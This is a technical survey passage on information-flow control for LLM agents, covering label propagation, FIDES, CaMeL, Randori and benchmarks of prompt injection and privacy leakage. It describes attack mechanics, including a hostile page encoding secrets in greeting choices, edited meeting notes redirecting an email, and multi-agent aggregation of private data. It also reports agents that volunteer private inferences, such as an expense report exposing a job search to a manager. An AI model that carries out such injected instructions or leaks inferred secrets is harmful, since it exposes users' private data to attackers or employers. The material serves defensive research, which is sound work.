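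This works only if the system recognises the copies. It can match identical files automatically, but a news agency story that appears on twenty sites with different headlines looks like twenty sources. Treating them as separate errs on the side of caution, but it contributes to label creep.

### What one merged number hides

Sensitivity and distrust are better kept as separate scores, because a combined score can hide which problem a draft has. If the probability rule were used to combine them, the salary email would get 1 − 0.2 × 0.9405, or about 0.81. A draft with no private data but a distrust of 0.81 would get the same score, even though the two need different treatment. Taking out the salaries would fix most of the problem with the email but do nothing for the other draft.

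Sensitivity alone is not enough to decide whether a disclosure is acceptable. The same private field may be authorised for one tool, purpose or sink and forbidden for another, which is the premise of *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a test set of 1,150 synthetic business workflows and 1,000 cases adapted from public benchmarks. For example, a salary belongs in a message to the payroll provider but not in a calendar invitation, although its sensitivity is 0.8 in both. The nine agents tested could often call the right tools but did not consistently work out which private data each tool needed. To make this distinction, a system has to keep sensitivity, distrust, origins and permitted purposes separate until it judges a particular action.

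### Weights along a chain

Data often passes through several model calls before it reaches a sink. One simple rule multiplies the weight by a fixed factor at each step, on the assumption that every summary loses part of its source. If the factor is one half, about 3% of the weight remains after five steps. The sensitivity of the salaries falls from 0.8 to 0.025, and the distrust of the web page falls from 0.05 to about 0.0016.

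This may be reasonable for private content that is diluted, for instance when an agent turns 300 salaries into department averages and then into a single total. It is wrong for anything short enough to survive a summary. A bank account number or an instruction to copy all invoices to an outside address can pass through five summaries unchanged, and an attacker will choose wording that survives. The safer default for distrust is therefore no reduction, unless a step strictly limits what can pass through, for example by allowing only a choice between eight price tiers.

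Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme is at the other extreme. When an agent fails validation, the scheme penalizes every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six downstream agents and left the other ten running. That outcome follows from the rule, so it is not evidence of how far real errors spread.

Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, measured how changes travel through three pipelines of language model calls. Two of these, called System P and System Q, were enterprise chat systems in production, and the third was a public question-answering pipeline. The researchers compared runs in which the same input had produced slightly different intermediate results. They scored the difference between two outputs according to type: a changed category counts as 1, for example, while the difference between two texts depends on how far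 apart their meanings are. The sensitivity of a connection from step i to step j is the average ratio of the two changes:

σᵢⱼ = average of (change in j's output / change in i's output).

A connection with σ above 1 amplifies changes, and one below 1 absorbs them.

| Pipeline | Connection | σ |
|---|---|---|
| System Q | Fast planning model → step that reorders search results | 9.02 |
| Question answering | First search query → second search query | 3.23 |
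| System P | Query rewriter → document search | 1.13 |
| System P | Planner → answer writer | 1.07 |
| System Q | Step that reorders search results → answer writer | 0.34 |
| Question answering | Second search → answer | 0.28 |

The values range from 0.28 to 9, so no single factor would fit every step. Nilayam and Nayak multiply the sensitivities along a path to estimate its overall effect. In System P, this gave 0.356 from the query rewriter to the answer, against a measured 0.366. From another early step, it gave 0.916, against a measured 0.879. Both estimates are close, but they are only two comparisons in one system. The rewriter also has three routes to the answer, and 0.356 is the product along the strongest. If the effects of all three added up, the total would be about 1.03.

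Averages also hide the cases that matter most for security. In System P, the connection from rewriter to search has an average of 1.13 but a median of 0.65. Most changes shrink, but a minority grow by up to about seven times. This typically happens when one changed word causes the search to return different documents, so an attacker would look for such a word.

The size of a change is also different from the chance that any change gets through. The researchers measure this chance with what they call occurrence-lift:

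λᵢⱼ = P(j changes | i changes) − P(j changes | i does not change).

For the same connection, this measure is 0.994, meaning that almost any change to the query changes the search results, though usually by a smaller amount. It is better suited to a distrust weight, because a small change can be enough for an attack.

In some runs of System P, a moderate change by the rewriter (about 0.23) became a larger one in the search results (0.37) and then almost disappeared at the planner (0.01). But that small change included a switch of category, which sent the pipeline down a different path. When the researchers swapped the rewriter's prompt, 37.5% of runs took a different path, compared with 12.9% when they only repeated the same input. A weight proportional to the size of the change would have been close to zero at the planner, where the pipeline changed path.

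The study did not involve attacks or private data, so its ratios cannot serve directly as reduction factors for risk weights. The ratios also apply only to the systems as tested, and Nilayam and Nayak recommend measuring again after any large change to the model or prompt.

### Harmless items that reveal a secret

All these rules have the same weakness, which is that they use only the weights of the separate inputs and ignore what the inputs reveal together. Suppose one file lists names by staff number and another lists pay by staff number. Neither file alone reveals what any named person earns, but together they reveal what everyone earns. If each file has a sensitivity of 0.1, the maximum is 0.1 and the sum is 0.2, although the pair is as sensitive as a single list of names and pay. No formula that uses only the weights can fix this, because it would have to give the same result for two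 canteen rotas with weights of 0.1 each.

The problem remains when information is measured in bits. If someone hides a secret yes/no answer by combining it with a coin toss, the coded answer and the coin toss each carry zero bits about the secret on their own, but together they carry one bit, which is the entire secret.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how often agents reveal such combinations without an attacker. In its opening example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor and a web search about non-compete clauses. It concludes that the user may be looking for a new job, and includes this in a report that goes to the user's manager.

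The test set, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 synthetic cases, each with a sensitive conclusion that no single tool result supports but some combination of two or more does. The model is given six tool descriptions, chooses which tools to use, receives prepared results and writes an answer. Between two and five of the tools are essential. Each essential result contains both something the task requires and part of the evidence for the conclusion, so the model has to read that evidence to do the task, but it can finish without stating the conclusion.

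The six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the conclusion in 88.6%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest leak rate at 86.4%. The average rate rose with the number of essential tools:

| Essential tools | Tasks completed | Conclusion revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% |

Most of the rise occurs between two and three tools. The groups contain different cases, so the table does not prove that adding a tool to a given task makes a leak more likely.

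Simple remedies had limited effect. With reasoning switched off, adding any one of three privacy instructions to the prompt lowered the leak rate of four models from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%. Reasoning alone lowered it to 81.4%, and reasoning with the best instruction lowered it to 69.8%. But the reasoning text revealed the conclusion in 82.4% of cases, which matters if anyone else can read that text or the system stores it. Qiao and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen3-32B, on examples of safe and unsafe answers. On a separate set of 500 cases, its leak rate fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, and it still completed 97.4% of the tasks.

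These rates come from tests in which someone had given the models the pieces of a secret, so they do not measure how often this happens in real work, as Qiao and colleagues point out. Language models also helped to write the cases and judge the answers. People who checked 30% of the test set agreed with the judgements of task completion and leakage about 90% of the time.

### When someone collects the pieces deliberately

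Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested a hostile agent that collects pieces of data from several others. In one example, three different agents hold customer names, medical device purchases and insurance claims. An attacker who links the three can work out that a man with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring his own heart.

The study used 119 scenarios with both sensitive and harmless combinations. The attacker, played by Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan of which questions to ask, so the results approximate the worst case. Each cell below gives the share of secrets that the attacker failed to obtain, then the share of harmless questions that still got a correct answer.

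| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons about its own data only | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Agents also know the sensitive combinations and past queries | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Agents also estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| One agent votes several times, and any objection blocks | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
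| Agents share their query histories, and any one can block | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

The defenders in the top row did worse than their scores suggest. With Qwen3-32B as the defender, the attacker obtained 69% of the secrets, exactly the rate at which harmless questions succeeded. The two rates also matched for Gemini. These defenders apparently did not distinguish attacks from harmless questions, and the 31% and 34% counted as "protected" were probably cases where the attacker failed to put the pieces together.

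Patil and colleagues favour the last defence because it protects most secrets while answering more harmless questions than the other strong defences do on Qwen and Gemini. But it has the highest average of the two percentages only on Gemini, and most of the gaps at the top are smaller than two points, which is little for a study of this size. A more important limitation is that every defence except the one in the top row received a list of the sensitive combinations, which somebody in a real company would have to write.

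### Leaks along a line of agents

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined agents that work one after another. Agent i has a private variable Sᵢ, such as an internal rule, and passes its output Oᵢ to the next agent. The secrets are independent of each other. If the output of each agent carries at most εᵢ of information about its own secret, they prove that the final output of N agents satisfies

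I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ,

where I stands for mutual information, the average amount that one thing reveals about another. For five agents with the same ε, the limit is 31ε. They conclude that leaks grow along the line and that early agents matter most.

Their own assumptions give a much lower limit. With two agents,

I(O₂; S₁, S₂) = I(O₂; S₂) + I(O₂; S₁ | S₂) ≤ ε₂ + I(O₁; S₁) ≤ ε₂ + ε₁.

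The middle step holds because the second agent gets information about S₁ only through O₁, and S₂ is independent of both. Repeating the argument gives a plain sum for any number of agents, so five agents can leak at most 5ε. The doubling comes from a loose step in the proof, so the theorem is not evidence that leaks multiply or that early agents contribute most of the leakage.

The experiments used small Qwen and LLaMA models in chains of two to five agents. Asif and Amiri used a neural network to estimate the information in each output, then trained the agents with a penalty on that estimate. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B on medical questions.

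| Agents | Training | Average information per agent | Secrets the attacker failed to guess | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 42% | 95% |
| 2 | With penalty | 0.06 | 81% | 89% |
| 5 | Ordinary | 1.05 | 21% | 87% |
| 5 | With penalty | 0.14 | 70% | 81% |

The penalty greatly reduced leakage but lowered scores on ordinary tasks by about six points. The attacker's failures are better evidence of the reduction than the information estimate, which the training directly lowered. Without the penalty, longer lines of agents leaked more, even though the fourth agent was supposed to rewrite text for privacy and the fifth to check compliance. The table averages leakage over agents, so this increase means that agents in longer lines leaked more about their own secrets on average. The theorem does not predict this, because it concerns total leakage.

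A sum in bits is therefore a valid limit when each secret belongs to one agent and the secrets are independent. It does not cover the recruiter in the expense report, because nobody held that secret and it could be inferred only from the combined data.

To catch a combination like that, a system has to assign weights to sets of data as well as to single items. An operator could give a file of names and a file of pay figures a sensitivity of 0.1 each, and give the pair 0.8. If outputs carry their lineage, the system can detect that both files contributed to the same draft, even if the agent read them an hour apart. But twenty sources have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more, so an operator can list only the dangerous ones that somebody has thought of. For the rest, the system has to check the conclusions in the finished text.

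## Carrying labels through a model by marking everything it reads

Any rule for combining weights depends on which inputs affected the output. With a language model, nobody can be certain which ones did, because any word in the context may change any word of the reply. The cautious rule is to treat every input as having had an effect and apply Denning's operator to all the labels in the context, which gives the reply their most restrictive combination. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this rule into FIDES, an experimental planner from Microsoft. A planner is the part of an agent that passes messages between the model and the tools and decides what happens next.

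A label in FIDES has an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which can be a list of the people who may read the data. Combining two lists keeps only the names on both. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read the payroll file, and Cara and Dev may read the board minutes, a summary of both may go only to Cara. An agent that reads ten files with different lists may end up with text that it can't send to anyone.

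### One email, step by step

FIDES keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it as messages arrive. Before each tool call, it checks two policies. The first allows an action with consequences, such as sending an email, only if the tool and its arguments were chosen in a trusted context. The second allows a call that sends data out only if everyone who will see the data has permission to read it.

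The table follows the salary example through a basic planner that uses the cautious rule. The operator has decided that opening a page or a file has no consequences.

| Step | Policy check | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request arrives | None | Trusted, public |
| The model asks for the vendor's page, and the page arrives | Passes | Untrusted, public |
| The model asks for the salary spreadsheet, and its contents arrive | Passes | Untrusted, payroll staff only |
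| The model drafts an email to the vendor | Fails both policies | Unchanged |

The web page made the context untrusted, and the vendor is not on the spreadsheet's list of readers, so even a draft that names only the price tier fails. An assistant that opened the spreadsheet first would be blocked earlier, when it tried to fetch the page, because the fetch sends the vendor's server a web address that the model would have written with the salaries in its context.

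The context label never comes down during the conversation. Suppose the employee now types "tell Dana I'll be ten minutes late". The request is trusted, but the model reads it along with everything before it, so its reply is untrusted and FIDES blocks the email. FIDES will block every later email too, even if the vendor's page was harmless. Biba's low-water mark had the same fault. Starting a new conversation clears the label but also erases everything the agent had learned.

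A tool's result also inherits the labels of the data the tool read and the arguments it received. If the model chose its search terms after reading an untrusted page, the search results are therefore labeled untrusted, even if they come from a trusted database.

Costa and colleagues prove that these restrictions guarantee explicit secrecy, which means that no step copies secret data, or anything computed from it, into a public place. The property does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of steps. If an agent contacts a debt-advice service only when a bank balance is low, the contact can reveal the low balance, whatever the message contains. Preventing this would require forbidding almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

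### Keeping the content away from the planner

A planner can avoid the problem by handling data without reading it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores each result under a name and passes only the name to the privileged model.

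To summarise an email, the privileged model tells the software to fetch it as $VAR1, pass $VAR1 to the quarantined model for a summary, and display the result, $VAR2. Hidden instructions in the email may spoil the summary, but they never reach the model that can call tools. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's output only when the output is a label from a fixed set and the software has checked that it belongs to that set.

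Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and more awkward to use, and it fails if one programming mistake passes untrusted text to the privileged model. It also cannot protect a user who pastes hostile text into the request.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap, which Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model will then follow its original plan with the wrong address and send the document to the attacker, even though it never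 read the attacker's text.

The DeepMind system, CaMeL, adds labels to close this gap. Before any outside data arrives, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Bob's address comes from the notes, so it carries their label. A policy can then refuse to send email to an address from an untrusted source, or ask the user to approve the email first.

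FIDES keeps the step-by-step loop, so its planner can choose each action after seeing the previous result. It hides a piece of data only if showing it would make the context label more restrictive. In an email, the planner might see a trusted date while the untrusted body stays in a variable. With this method, the salary task could run as follows:

1. Fetch the vendor's page and store it as #page.
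2. Read the spreadsheet and store it as #salaries.
3. Ask a quarantined model which of eight tiers fits, using #page and #salaries, and store the answer as #tier.
4. Send #tier to the sales address in the employee's request.

The planner has read only the request, so its context stays trusted and public, and the later email to Dana can go out. The policy for step 4 can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted content in the message. But #tier still carries the spreadsheet's list of readers, and the vendor is not on it. To allow the email to the vendor, the operator needs a rule that a choice among eight tiers reveals too little to matter.

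Some tasks require the planner to have more information before it can continue. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model outputs yes or no, the planner reads that output, and a second quarantined call extracts the details into a variable for the calendar tool. A malicious email can still cause a false yes or a wrong time, but it cannot pass new instructions to the planner.

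### What restricted answers can reveal

FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, and it orders types by how much information they can carry. A yes/no answer ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then accept a yes/no answer from an untrusted source but refuse free text. Accepting the restricted answer is a limited form of declassification when the source is secret, and of endorsement when the source is untrusted.

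The limit on one answer does not hold for a series, because twenty yes/no replies can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities. An assistant can find Jones's salary to the nearest pound, if it is below about a million pounds, by asking whether he earns more than £500,000 and then halving the remaining range with each question. Likewise, a hostile page that determines twenty answers can select any one of about a million paths through a plan, if the plan has that many.

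The type label does not count the answers. In any lattice, combining a label with itself leaves it unchanged, so twenty yes/no answers together still have the type "yes/no". This property prevents double counting when an agent rereads the same page, but here it hides the increase in information released. A system that accepts short answers needs a separate running total of the bits released from each source.

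### The original tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. They also ran each task with prompt injections in the data the agent would read. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the number of successful attacks, excluding cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged.

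| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

Weighting each setting by its number of tasks, the unprotected agent completed about 79 of the 97 tasks. The cautious rule alone cut this to about 40, and FIDES raised it to about 50. The paper's headline gain of 8% is over the basic planner with checks, so it does not measure how much protection reduces task completion.

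Travel was an exception because its policies let many tools run in an untrusted context, so the basic planner lost nothing and FIDES only added complexity. A better model reduced this problem. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model also from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic planner with checks rose to 16 points. The paper also reports that FIDES lost only 6.3% of tasks, but that figure is for o1 with the policy checks switched off.

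AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The absence of successful attacks therefore shows only that the enforcement worked when the labels were right. An operator would have to label the data without knowing which fields attacks will use. The tests also left out the restricted answer types, so they provide no evidence about how well those work.

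CaMeL's own evaluation also used AgentDojo, with models from 2025 or earlier. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL removed nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Two attacks succeeded. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document instructed, and an attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text, which met the benchmark's definition of a successful attack.

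### Later tests by other researchers

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL again on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. Some attacked runs did not finish, and the table excludes them.

| CaMeL's policy checks | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacked runs that resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
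| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped almost every attack by itself. The policy checks stopped the rest but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. The benchmark also makes separation look especially good, because in about two-thirds of its banking pairs the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. An attacker who knew about the separation would target the arguments instead, as in the case of Bob's address, and the checks would then matter more.

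*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will cause fewer tasks to fail as models become better at planning and writing code. This is probably true of tasks that fail because the model handles variables badly, as the gain from GPT-4o to o1 suggests. Better models will not help with tasks that the policy forbids. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an untrusted file, a strict policy blocks the request however capable the model is. GPT-5.2 did no better than MiMo once the checks were on.

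CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks that weaker models completed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested it on 40 newly generated workspace cases. With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5%, but the agent completed only 32.5% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 70% without a defence. With PromptArmor, another defence in the test, 12.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 75% of tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 25% to 2.5% and task completion from 35% to 25%.

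FIDES has had less outside testing. *APPA* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested two FIDES configurations. Under the paper's "chaos" prompt setting, one of them completed 36% to 45% of tasks without a successful attack, depending on the model, while APPA completed 69% to 77%. *APPA* selected both configurations and doesn't extend its conclusions to every policy FIDES could enforce.

The two designs may also differ in token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version had a token overhead of 1.88 times the unprotected agent's use. The overhead was 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which sent the full history to its planner at every step. The study also found that a fake cookie banner could still mislead the agent, because the models checking the screen struggled to tell it from a real one.

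Using only part of CaMeL's design may achieve little. *INFUSE* (2026) derived a policy from the user's request, as CaMeL does, and used it to filter an ordinary agent's commands, but omitted the interpreter and the quarantined model. Across five models, the rate of successful attacks was indistinguishable from the rate without a defence. This is evidence against the simplified filter rather than the full CaMeL design.

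These results do not show how CaMeL would fare against attackers who adapt to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have raised success rates from near zero to above 90% against defences that rely on the model's own behaviour. CaMeL should be harder to defeat by rewording an injection, because rewording does not change the injection's label. However, the study left adaptive testing of CaMeL to future work.

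### What can be guaranteed when the model is random

A language model may give different replies to the same prompt, so nobody can prove what it will do. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component. Garby and colleagues instead prove something about the labels around the model, without relying on how the model behaves.

The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents. Its programs can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model has written. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. In the proofs, the model is an unknown function that gives the probability of each reply to each conversation.

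The classic guarantee is noninterference, which means that changing secret inputs does not change public outputs. A random model may give different public outputs on two runs even if the secret stays the same, so the guarantee has to be about probabilities. If two starting points differ only in their secrets, each public output should be equally likely from both.

Policy checks complicate this, because a check may stop one run and not the other. Garby and colleagues allow the probabilities to differ only as far as stopped or unfinished runs could explain. They require the larger of the two probabilities for each public result, summed over all public results, to be at most 1.

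Suppose an agent answers "approve" or "refer", and the secret is whether a salary is high or low.

| Result | High salary | Low salary | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Refer | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Run does not finish | 0.10 | 0.05 | Not counted |

The larger values add up to exactly 1, so the agent just passes. Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on the difference between the two sets of public results:

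½ Σ |p(result) − q(result)| ≤ (u_p + u_q) / 2,

where p and q are the two sets of probabilities and u_p and u_q are the chances that a run does not finish. Here both sides equal 0.075. If every run finishes, the right side is zero and the probabilities must be identical.

Every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, provably has this property. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the proofs. The result holds even if an attacker has taken over the model, because it assumes nothing about the model's replies. It does not guarantee useful replies or correctly labelled data.

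The proofs matter because errors in tracking labels are easy to miss. Garby and colleagues found one such error in CaMeL's interpreter. The following program, in which the account balance is secret, illustrates it.

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, no email goes out. The recipient therefore learns whether the balance is above the threshold, although the interpreter detected no secret data reaching the email. LLMbda prevents this by stopping a program before it changes a public variable inside a secret condition.

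CaMeL also retries failed programs, using code outside the interpreter. Whether a policy stopped an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that features of Python make it difficult to strongly guarantee how information flows, and recommended a purpose-built language with simpler conditions and limited loops.

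Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to build an agent called Randori. Randori first tries out its program on artificial data, so it can correct errors without bringing untrusted text into its planning. It may also endorse particular untrusted values, but it must choose which ones when it writes the program, before it sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2 and all checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on.

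Attacks succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed what it read, so the labels no longer blocked the payment. The proof still guarantees that secrets are protected in such a case, but it cannot show that the endorsed payment instructions were trustworthy.

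### Label creep and graded labels

Randori's exceptions let it complete tasks that strict labels would have blocked. Without them, label creep reduced its completed runs from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared different numbers and arrangements of agents and different ways of sharing tools among them. Giving sensitive tools to separate agents reduced the loss from label creep, but even an ideal arrangement could not reliably prevent it. In the salary example, some fact from the spreadsheet has to reach the vendor, however many agents it passes through.

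*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case label explosion, where every output carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. It proposes three possible responses:

- **Graded labels.** Replace the hard label with a record of how much information an output carries about each labelled input.
- **Interventions.** Remove or change some inputs and measure how the agent's actions change.
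- **Tracing inside the model.** Work out how the model computes its answer well enough to follow information through that computation.

A graded label would distinguish the versions of the salary email. The operator could set a limit in bits that allows the price tier but blocks the whole sheet, instead of blocking both. A label could also record that the vendor's page had a large influence on the choice of tier but none on the recipient.

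The numbers are hard to find. Counting the possible answers is useful only when the answers are restricted. For free text, the system has to estimate the amount. The other two proposals are ways to do that, so they could complement graded labels by supplying the numbers.

An estimate lacks the guarantee that makes hard labels attractive. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a check is right 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker would learn from each failure. Accidental over-sharing is different because nobody is searching for the cases where the estimate is wrong. An operator might therefore use graded labels to decide how much of a user's own data an email may contain, and keep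 hard labels for untrusted content that could trigger a payment.

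## Estimating influence from outside the model

Under strict labelling, an assistant that had read the vendor's page and the salary spreadsheet could no longer tell Dana that a colleague would be ten minutes late. Neither source affected that message, and a system with evidence of this could let the message through. Four kinds of test check for such influence using only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can work on commercial models whose internals are hidden.

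| Method | What it compares | Extra model calls for one output |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive propagation | How likely the same answer is with and without the restricted sources | With two labels, one to score the answer and one to write a new one |
| Removal | What the agent does with and without a source | One per source, times the number of repeats |
| Text matching | The wording or meaning of a source and of the output | None, apart from a small model that compares meanings |
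| A judge | A second model's opinion of which sources the output used | One per judge, or one per source |

Permissive propagation also needs the probability of each token in the answer, which not every provider supplies.

### Keeping only the labels an answer needs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a smaller set of sources that supports an equally good answer, and keep only the labels of that set. Their method has five steps:

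1. The model answers the request with every source in its context.
2. The system removes all sources above some less restrictive label and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same answer.
3. If the answer is still likely enough, the system tries labels that are less restrictive still.
4. It chooses one of the lowest labels that passed, and the model writes a new answer from the sources that label allows.
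5. The system returns the new answer with the lower label and discards the old one.

The test in step 2 uses perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

The system may drop the label if removing the restricted sources raises the answer's perplexity by no more than a tolerance, λ. Siddiqui and colleagues set λ to 0.2 in their test on agents. If the answer's tokens have a typical probability of 0.8 with all sources and 0.7 without the restricted ones, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.43 and the system may drop the label. If the probability falls to 0.5, perplexity rises to 2 and the label stays.

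With only two labels, such as trusted and untrusted, this takes two extra calls, and the scoring call takes little compute because the model doesn't generate any text. The worst case takes much more, since fourteen sources with separate labels can form 16,384 sets. The search saves time by abandoning a branch as soon as one set fails, on the assumption that extra documents never make an answer less likely. This is not always true, so the search can miss a set that would have worked.

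Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 40 short agent conversations. In 20 of them, the answer could safely lose its untrusted label. Their method removed the label in 17 of those 20 with a small Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and in 19 with a large one (70 billion). Asking the models which sources had mattered worked in 9 and 16 cases, respectively. On questions about news articles, 647 answers could have had a better label, and the method found it for 57% of them with the small model and 39% with the large one. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and asking worked much better with the larger model, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller today.

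Permissive propagation would give the message to Dana a less restrictive label, because the model can write it from the employee's request alone. It would not do this for the email that names a price tier, because the model needs the staff count to work out the tier. An attacker can add distracting text that stops the system from finding a less restrictive label, which blocks useful work but does not leak anything.

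### Why the system writes a new answer

Step 4 is useful even though the system already has an answer that passed the test. The model wrote that answer with the secret sources in its context, and the test can miss small traces of them.

Suppose a hostile page contains an instruction for the assistant to begin an email with "Hello" if a secret file lists job cuts and "Hi" if it does not. Without the file, the two greetings are equally likely. In a 50-token email, lowering one token's probability from 1 to 0.5 raises perplexity by only 1.4%. If perplexity starts at 1.25 and λ is 0.2, the email could contain ten such choices, which together carry ten bits about the secret file, and still pass.

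A judge who declares the secret file unimportant lowers the email's label but leaves in the choices that the file influenced. A new email written without the file cannot contain those choices, so if the test was wrong, the operator gets a worse answer instead of a leak. Siddiqui and colleagues found that in conversations where the restricted source was necessary, new answers written without it scored about 0.3 lower than the originals on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with a reference answer.

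Their guarantee covers the wording of the new answer, but not the choice of label, which the system made using the secret file. Suppose an outsider asks whether Jones is leaving, and the public files do not mention it. If the secret file does not mention Jones either, the full answer is "I have no information", the test passes and the system sends the reply. If the secret file does mention Jones, the full answer is different, the label stays secret and the outsider gets no reply, which reveals that Jones is in the file. An operator can prevent this leak by choosing the permitted label first and giving the model only the sources that label allows. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this also makes the search unnecessary.

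### Removing one source at a time

A more direct test removes a source and checks whether the agent still takes the same action. Its influence score is

P(action | all sources) − P(action | all sources except this one).

Deleting a tool result may change the agent's behaviour simply by confusing it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes replacing the result with a neutral one of the same form, such as "No relevant information found."

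Removing one document at a time fails to measure the influence of duplicated content. In one example from Siddiqui and colleagues, a question asks for two people's social security numbers and dates of birth. Document A has both facts about the first person, while B has the second person's number, C has that person's date of birth, and D has both. Removing B, C or D alone changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero, although the answer fails if all three are missing. A secret that appears in two files would seem to have come from neither, and an attacker could hide an instruction's influence by planting the instruction on two pages.

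Permissive propagation avoids this because it tests sets of sources. Here it should find that A, B and C together are enough, and so are A and D. If D is trusted and B is not, the system can answer from A and D and drop B's label.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, also handles duplicates. It averages a source's effect over every possible order of adding the sources. For the second person's details, it gives D two-thirds of the credit and B and C one-sixth each. An exact calculation can require generating an answer for every possible set of sources. The shares also measure harm poorly, because two copies of a secret get half the credit each even though either copy reveals all of it.

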